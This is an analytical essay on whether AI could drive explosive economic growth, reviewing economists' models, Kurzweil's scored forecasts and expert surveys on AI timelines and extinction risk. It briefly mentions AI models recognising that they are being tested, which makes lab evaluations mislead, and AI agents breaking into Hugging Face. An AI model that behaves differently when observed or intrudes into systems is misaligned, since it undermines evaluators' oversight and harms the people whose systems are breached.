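Laboratory tests of AI can mislead if the models recognize that they are being tested. Economists instead look for a singularity in figures that governments already collect, such as output. If machines took over most of the work of inventing and making things, output should grow faster and faster, which anyone could check. An improvement also adds to measured output only to the extent that people pay for it. Chips may be a million times faster than they were, but the added speed affects the economy only through what people use the chips for.

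Economists have proposed thresholds for such a change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) chose growth of 20% a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* used 30% a year for the world economy. For comparison, output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, a period that included electrification, air travel and the internet.

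### Hanson's three speeds

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that growth had already jumped twice. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming communities doubled every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If another jump of similar size came, Hanson wrote, the world economy would double in between a week and a month.

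His own figures give a slightly slower pace. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. The shorter times match an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred formula gave a doubling time of 6.3 years for a fully industrial economy, faster than the world has ever grown, and 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next growth mode. The other formula fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gave a range of two and a half weeks to four years for the next mode. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold.

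Hanson also checked what each formula would have predicted from the data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The second formula predicted a 35-fold rise, but his preferred one only a 22-fold rise.

The data for the distant past are also sparse. Nobody measured output before modern times, so economic historians infer it from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99% of the period, Hanson relied on two population estimates, too few to show whether growth was steady.

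The more basic problem is that there have been only two jumps. In a comment collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asked how anyone could assume that a third would follow, or that all three would obey a simple formula. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either. Both are right, because the two jumps are good evidence that growth can change by a large factor but provide little evidence about the size or date of another. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out that, by Hanson's logic, a fourth jump could come within days of the third and bring a doubling time of seconds. The pattern must therefore break at some point, and may already have broken.

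Hanson's economic reasoning is more persuasive than his extrapolation. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a machine that could replace people would affect nearly the whole economy. Factories could make these machines far faster than parents and schools can raise and train people, and the machines would get cheaper as computers did. This could speed up growth a great deal, but it doesn't imply any particular doubling time.

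### How a booming sector can shrink

Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, wanted to know when cheap computing would speed up the whole economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily people replace other goods with information as information gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu used the same concept to study AI companies. Nordhaus observed that consumers may love their phones but can't eat what the phones produce.

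Suppose people spend $20 of every $100 on computing, and the price of computing then halves repeatedly while other prices stay the same. Each halving multiplies the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else by 0.5^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| Elasticity (σ) | Computing's share at first | After one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
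| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 23% | 59% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, if the price of computing halves ten times relative to everything else, people use 32 times as much of it in relative terms. But each unit costs about a thousandth as much, so they spend little on it. If productivity in computing rises by 10% a year, the ten halvings take about 70 years, and the sector's contribution to annual growth falls over that time from 2 percentage points to less than 0.1. Similarly, farming employed roughly four in ten American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than one in fifty today, largely because farmers became so productive.

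Nordhaus found a more dramatic possibility in production. If companies can easily replace labour with "information capital" such as computers and software, that capital eventually does nearly all the work. It also helps to produce more of itself. Output growth then approaches

g = h + s × Y/K

where h is the yearly improvement in the technology, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Better technology keeps raising Y/K, so growth accelerates. Suppose h is 10%, s is 20% and Y/K starts at 0.5. Growth is then 20% a year. Y/K doubles about every seven years, which raises growth to 30% after seven years, 50% after fourteen and 90% after twenty-one. As Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. The result is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, so it never becomes infinite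 at a finite date.

In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a fixed number of workers, growth took about 70 years to go "off the charts". Labour's share of income fell towards zero, but by year 80 wages were growing 200% a year because the economy had become so large. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital makes up a shrinking share of production costs, and growth per person eventually stops.

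### Seven tests

Nordhaus derived seven tests from the model, one of what people buy and six of how companies produce. He applied them to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| A singularity would mean | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away, reducing growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
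| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive; 80% around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a rising rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | It shrank slightly relative to output | Negative |
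| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive; more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Nordhaus got the two dates by extending past trends until capital's share reached 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% a year in his simulation. He gave the first date a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he included in the trend.

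The five negative results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014. The two projected dates are much less well supported. Economists disagree about why capital's share of income rose, and some attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors, neither of which involves intelligent machines. A straight-line projection also doesn't fit Nordhaus's own model, in which capital growth accelerates. If the model is right, extending the trend from the slow early years could put the date much too late.

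Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official figures miss most of what Silicon Valley produces, because many digital services are free. Nordhaus answered that companies buy about three quarters of information technology, and that any benefit to an airline, for example, should show up in the airline's own output. Consumers' purchases of the technology came to about 2.5% of the economy. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in that share by 10 points a year, the error in the total would be 0.25 points (2.5% of 10), ten times the 0.025 points Nordhaus calculated. An error of that size would matter in a debate about ordinary growth, which averaged 1.3%, but it could not hide growth of 20%.

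Nordhaus published a revised version of the paper in a journal as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) and kept the conclusion that the singularity is "not near". He added a direct test of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, the most important number in his theory, but the estimate was too close to 1 to tell whether the elasticity was above or below it.

### Tasks that stay hard

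The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to individual tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first appeared in 2017. They observe that production needs many tasks, and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs people to wash patients. As machines make some tasks almost free, total output depends increasingly on the tasks that remain slow and expensive, which economists call weak links.

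Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Machines then take over 90 tasks and do them at no cost. If the displaced workers stay idle, output can rise at most tenfold. If they all move to the other ten tasks, it can rise up to a hundredfold. Either gain would be enormous, but growth would stop there until machines could do more of the remaining tasks.

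Weak links can also make rapid automation look like ordinary growth. If the number of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, and workers keep moving to the tasks that remain, the ceiling in this example rises by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the past century. Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly show that continuous automation is compatible with steady growth. The limit disappears only if machines can do every task, including research, because output then depends on machines that build more machines, and growth can explode.

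Whether weak links hold back a runaway economy therefore depends on how quickly the last tasks are automated. Hanson compared automation to a rising sea that floods one task after another. He expected it eventually to reach a wide plateau, where a small improvement would let machines take over a huge number of jobs at once. He was thinking of copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most mental tasks. Current AI is much more uneven. It can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but it can't change a tyre unless someone builds it a capable and affordable body. This makes gradual growth more likely for now, although robots could improve too.

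The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a related objection to models in which AI replaces all labour. These models depend on the returns to adding machines not diminishing at all. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles at a finite rate. The point is mathematically sound, but the finite rate might still be very high. In a standard growth model with a fixed workforce, output per person grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − α, where α is capital's share of income. With progress of 1% a year, an α of 0.4 gives growth of 1.7%, about what rich countries have now. An α of 0.9 gives 10%, which is not a singularity, but the economy would still grow more than a hundredfold in 50 years.

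### Gordon's slowdown and Ford's paradox

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, expected growth to slow. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870 could happen only once. Running water, electric light, cars and antibiotics transformed nearly every part of life. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work, and brought only about a decade of faster productivity growth, from the mid-1990s. He also expected an ageing population, rising inequality and weaker gains in education to hold growth back. Modis reached a similar conclusion by fitting an S-curve to American output, but Gordon offered explanations for the slowdown.

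Gordon's history is a serious problem for Kurzweil, because under Kurzweil's law progress in general should have accelerated throughout this period. Gordon's forecast is less secure than his history, because most of the great inventions he describes replaced muscle or improved health, whereas a machine that could do research might produce further inventions. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* also observes that earlier slowdowns gave way to bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and concludes that nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

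In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that automation might prevent a singularity. Machines would be able to do most routine jobs long before they could surpass people, which would cause mass unemployment. People without wages would stop buying things, and companies would then have no reason to invest in the more advanced technology that a singularity requires.

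The first half of this argument is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. The money a company saves on wages goes to somebody else, such as its owners, its suppliers or, through lower prices, its customers. Those people can spend it, invest it in more machines or pay it in taxes that support the unemployed. Demand could still collapse if the owners hoarded the money, and governments might respond too slowly. But each company would still gain by automating before its rivals, even if together they destroyed their market, and armies don't need customers. Ford's paradox is a reason to fear a slump on the way to advanced AI, but it is unlikely to be a permanent barrier.

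### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised the question of elasticity in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), ten years before Nordhaus. He thought that much of Kurzweil's book was nonsense but that Moore's law deserved an answer. He asked how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price falls by 90% and they buy ten times as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity of demand is 1. Their spending halves if they buy only five times as much and doubles if they buy twenty times as much.

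If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes nearly free and almost disappears from the economy's accounts, and growth falls to the slow pace of everything else. If it is above 1, computing takes over one industry after another, and each speeds up in turn. Quiggin's example was telecommunications, where productivity growth had been 4 or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to about 70% around 1990 as the industry became digital. Growth continues at around 3% a year only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a balance economists call a knife-edge. In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above 1.

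One of his readers objected that the elasticity is a result of what computers can do. If they can do almost anything, people will keep finding uses for more computing, and the elasticity will be high. This is a good objection to using its past value in a forecast, because demand for computers that could only calculate is a poor guide to demand for computers that can do a lawyer's job.

In November 2026 Quiggin (2026) reissued another of his 2005 pieces on Kurzweil under the same title, with a new introduction on the AI boom. He wrote that demand for AI was growing fast as its price fell, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrived, AI could take over the economy. If not, it might transform only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found the second outcome somewhat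 more plausible, partly because one chart showed spending on AI use apparently levelling off, but added that no one could be certain.

### The economy in 2026

American output grew by a little over 2% in 2025 after inflation, and output per hour of work grew by between 2% and 3%. The second figure is higher than the average of about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but output per hour grew just as fast during the internet boom around 2000. No growth figure for 2026 has come near 20%, so there is no economic singularity yet by Nordhaus's definition, despite what some technology executives have said this year.

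Narrower figures have moved much more. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the number of companies incorporated through the payments company Stripe more than doubled in 2026, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50%, its largest recorded increase. The median new business was earning 50% more than new businesses had at the same stage a year earlier. However, Stripe serves many online and AI companies, so its customers are a poor sample of the economy, and some of the increase may have come from its competitors. In Census data, the number of one-person firms has risen by only 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. AI agents may be letting people run a business alone, but some of the new owners may have started one because they could not find a job.

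Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects much faster growth. In an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, published as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he argued that the singularity had begun. He granted that research productivity had fallen for half a century while the number of researchers rose, but thought AI could reverse the trend by supplying far more research labour. Part of his evidence was that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if writing code was only one of several things slowing them down, ten times as much code brings much less than ten times the progress.

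According to Asianet Newsable (2026), Clark also presented an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of 43%, or 9.4% a year over four years. If the starting figure is the total for 2025, the rise takes five years and the rate is 7.4%. If both output figures include inflation of 2% a year, real growth would be between 5% and 7%, similar to the American average of about 6% a year from 1962 to 1966. Even the highest of these rates is less than half of Nordhaus's threshold and far below Hanson's doubling within weeks. The scenario is therefore closer to the boom of the 1960s than to a singularity as economists define it.

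### Why slow growth can't rule out a break

A small sector can grow explosively for years before it noticeably affects national growth. Suppose that businesses run entirely by AI make up 0.1% of the economy and double in value every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 2.1% in the first year. Three years later it is 2.7%, which would not be unusual in a good year. It reaches nearly 5% after five years, 12% after seven and 47% after ten. Anyone who looked only at total output would have little warning until about the fifth year.

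This example assumes that the doubling continues, which weak links and falling prices might prevent. But it shows that sceptics can't treat steady growth as proof that no acceleration is coming. It also suggests two better indicators than total output: whether spending on AI keeps growing rapidly as its price falls, and whether that spending spreads from software to the rest of the economy. Nordhaus intended his tests to be used repeatedly in this way, as early warnings.

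In Aghion, Jones and Jones's account, growth can stay normal while machines take over most tasks, then accelerate once machines master the last few. An economist who tested for a singularity shortly before that point would correctly find none, but the result would be of little use as a forecast. People who expect a singularity can't cite weak growth as support either, because growth would look the same if no acceleration were coming. Slow growth is, however, evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy as a whole.

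Output is also a poor measure of danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made no visible difference to economic growth. A hard takeoff of the kind Vinge described would last perhaps 100 hours, so it would be over before the American government published its first estimate of output, which comes about a month after each quarter ends.

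## Scored predictions and surveys of experts

Economic statistics can confirm a break in the trend only after it has begun, so anyone who wants to know earlier has to rely on forecasts. Many forecasts in this debate gave dates that have since passed.

### Four forecasters and their dates

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did. Because he gave only a probability, one miss doesn't prove that he judged the evidence badly, but it is no reason to trust his judgment either.

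In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion calculations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. A Japanese supercomputer passed it in 2002, but nobody could make it think like a person. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold and moved his forecast for human-level machines to about 2040. He had been far too optimistic about machine intelligence even though hardware improved faster than he expected, which fits Allen and Greaves's complaint that faster machines only run existing programs faster.

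Vinge was right to doubt that the singularity would come before 2005, and his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity also remain open. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours typing to the computer and two hours to each of three people. The computer must fool at least two judges, and its median ranking for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people. Kapor argued that judges would be able to identify a machine that had no body or human life experience.

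In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet requires a much harder test, two hours with a determined judge. A machine might also fail by knowing too much or answering too fast. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if machines outdo people at most intellectual work by 2029, or win it with a machine that can't do most jobs.

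### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil says that 86% of his predictions came true. The figure comes from his 2010 review of the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86%. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. Earlier in 2010 he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and put his accuracy at 94%.

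The science journalist John Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil worded his predictions loosely enough to fit whatever happened. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Rennie pointed out that if Kurzweil meant only that small devices would take over much of a computer's work, people could already buy BlackBerry and Treo smartphones in 2005.

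Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil read his own words strictly or loosely as it suited him. When challenged about displays built into glasses, Kurzweil replied that he had never said they would be common. Yet he had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he defended this by claiming that many or most chips were already three-dimensional. A 2008 market study forecast that they would have only 6% of the non-memory chip market even by 2015.

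Kurzweil objected that an earlier critic had picked out seven predictions and ignored the rest. His complaint was reasonable, and the best way to answer it is for other people to score the whole list.

### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized two such exercises. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports the first, which split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, though most rated only some of them. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, worked separately. Armstrong later split the forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. The last row below uses the percentages in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

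| Who rated the predictions | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points on the 2009 predictions, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but both were far below Kurzweil's. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong also measured how much the raters disagreed about each statement, using the standard deviation of their ratings. This would be 0 if they all gave the same rating, about 1.4 if they spread their ratings evenly over the scale, and 2 if half chose each extreme. It averaged 0.97, which is moderate agreement. The raters were unanimous about only five statements, all of which they judged false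 and all of which concerned simulated presence or touch.

Armstrong's instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required raters to ignore how obvious a prediction was. Even a forecast that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true. This rule helped Kurzweil, but raters also had to judge the world as it was in 2019, so a device that arrived two years late counted as a failure.

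Without another forecaster's list from 1999 for comparison, it is hard to say whether 24% is a bad score for detailed forecasts made twenty years ahead. After the first exercise, Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

### Better on software than on bodies

The overall scores don't show the large differences between fields. A commenter on Armstrong's first exercise observed around 2020 that Kurzweil's software forecasts had done much better than his hardware and biology forecasts. In 1999 Kurzweil expected translation programs in ordinary conversation, glasses that caption speech, and wide use of neural networks, which were then out of fashion. All of this had happened or become possible by about 2019. He had also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

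Kurzweil correctly predicted that computer hardware would improve, but he overestimated how fast. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, to perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and was more than a thousand times too slow. The post leaves out graphics cards, which would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotubes to be a common material for computer circuits by then, but manufacturers still use silicon.

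His medical forecasts were much worse. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. He also had high hopes for drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In his 1999 book, an imaginary woman from the future tells him that, because of such treatments, most forms of cancer are no longer major killers, and he answers that he had not been willing to predict that. Rennie called this having it both ways. Cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

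Some forecasts about daily life failed because people didn't want what the technology offered. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019. The technology had existed for years, but most teaching and meetings still took place in person until the pandemic briefly made the forecast true in 2020.

This record makes some of his remaining dates more credible than others. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is mainly about software, where his predictions have been most accurate. The brain-scanning nanobots, the end of ageing and the 2045 merger depend on medicine and nanotechnology, where he has been far too optimistic.

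### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics seldom give dates, which makes their predictions harder to score. Modis did, and computer chips and internet use soon exceeded the limits he had forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also gave dates in his 2018 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which run to 2050. He predicted, for example, that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He began grading his predictions annually with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

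Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

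| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
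| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | AI researchers, in late 2024 | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. If progress is exponential, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

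The misses in the table are not independent, since one unexpectedly good period for AI could have caused them all. Todd also chose the comparisons, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also criticized his own forecast, calling his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off". The forecasters who expected no large effect on output or employment by now, including Todd, were right.

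The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, made a poor forecast of AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Hofstadter had changed his mind well before that. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but the machine that won in 1997 had none. In June 2022 he published some of GPT-3's absurd answers to absurd questions to show how little it understood. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that could rival human thought were very far off, but now he feared they would soon be as incomprehensible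 to people as people are to cockroaches.

His reversal carries some weight because it went against his life's work and his wishes. But he was reacting largely to how well the models used language, and he was not consistently impressed. That same summer he complained that GPT-4's imitation of his writing sounded nothing like him.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others the same question about machines taking over every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

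| Survey | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2024 survey, the date by which machines could take over every occupation is 56 years later than the date by which they could do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. The people who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine.

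The forecast dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three data points, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment.

Critics joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts and found that over a third had placed it 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. The newest survey fits that pattern, since its date of 2042 was 18 years away in 2024. But a date that was always 20 years away would get later over time, and AI Impacts' date is 19 years earlier than it was in 2016. The change looks less dramatic when compared with an older and smaller survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*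 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance, from answers gathered in 2012 and 2013.

The researchers' forecast for mathematics is a strong reason to doubt their other dates. They expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published a solution to one of those less than two years later. Their date for human-level AI may also be too late, although mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

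### Would progress explode?

In the 2016 survey, researchers with papers at two 2015 machine-learning conferences judged a version of Good's argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half gave it roughly even odds or better, and in 2022 that share was 54%. These respondents were not necessarily forecasting an explosion, because the argument was only that the feedback could cause one.

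The wording of such results can mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a later project in which a panel of experts regularly makes forecasts about AI. Its report originally presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to an update on *Introducing LEAP*.

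People who think AI will advance quickly don't necessarily expect an economic singularity, for which Nordhaus set a threshold of 20% annual growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 study that asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth up to 2030. When respondents assumed rapid progress in AI, only the AI specialists typically expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

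### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts also asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the newest survey, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at about 18%, because some researchers gave very large figures. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since 51% of the researchers put the risk at 10% or higher.

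Respondents give higher estimates when the question names a cause. In 2023 the median was 5% when no cause was named, but 10% when the question attributed the catastrophe to people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents apparently found the catastrophe more believable once the question explained how it could happen, which is also why vivid essays about runaway machines can persuade people more than they should.

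People who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. For its newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI might never open the invitation. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as seniority, but nobody can check whether the people who never answered hold different opinions. The newest survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

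Other groups give very different answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee at a Harvard talk put the risk between 40% and 60% before it began. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in efforts to prevent such catastrophes gave a median of 25%. People who attend a talk about a danger or work to prevent it are more likely than others to think it large. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models, whose median matched that of the researchers. The models had probably learned the figure from published polls, so their agreement adds no evidence.

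Some estimates sound alike but cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

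The word "catastrophe" can also cover much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 exceeded $100 billion.

Researchers also disagree about policy. In December 2024, 34% of researchers surveyed wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years and 34% wanted it to develop more slowly. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys' questions were too different to measure the change.

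### What expert opinion can establish

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts debated such risks for months. The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

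The experts were less wrong about mathematics, but that is not a good reason to trust them more about extinction. When the institute compared individuals, it found no clear link between accuracy on near-term questions and the level of concern about extinction. Predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting what it will do to people, and nobody has a track record on the second.

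Surveys can therefore refute the claim that only outsiders and science-fiction readers take the danger seriously. But the 10% figure isn't a measured risk like an insurer's estimate for house fires, because there are no past cases to count. Survey answers also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts' newest are two years old, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several prominent forecasters moved their dates forward within weeks this autumn.

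Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Most people who fear such disasters think they are more likely to be years away. If spring passes without one, that would not prove Christiano wrong, because he claimed only a reasonable chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took a greater risk with his reputation, because he now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 and may have to admit a mistake in little more than a year.

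## Experiments on AI that builds AI, and claims that the singularity has begun

Researchers can now look for the beginnings of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, as well as trying to forecast one. Good described a loop in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a still better one. Part of that loop now exists, since the leading companies use their models to help build the next ones. But a tool that speeds up human researchers is very different from a machine that designs its successor unaided. As long as people choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to train, the speed at which they do so limits progress.

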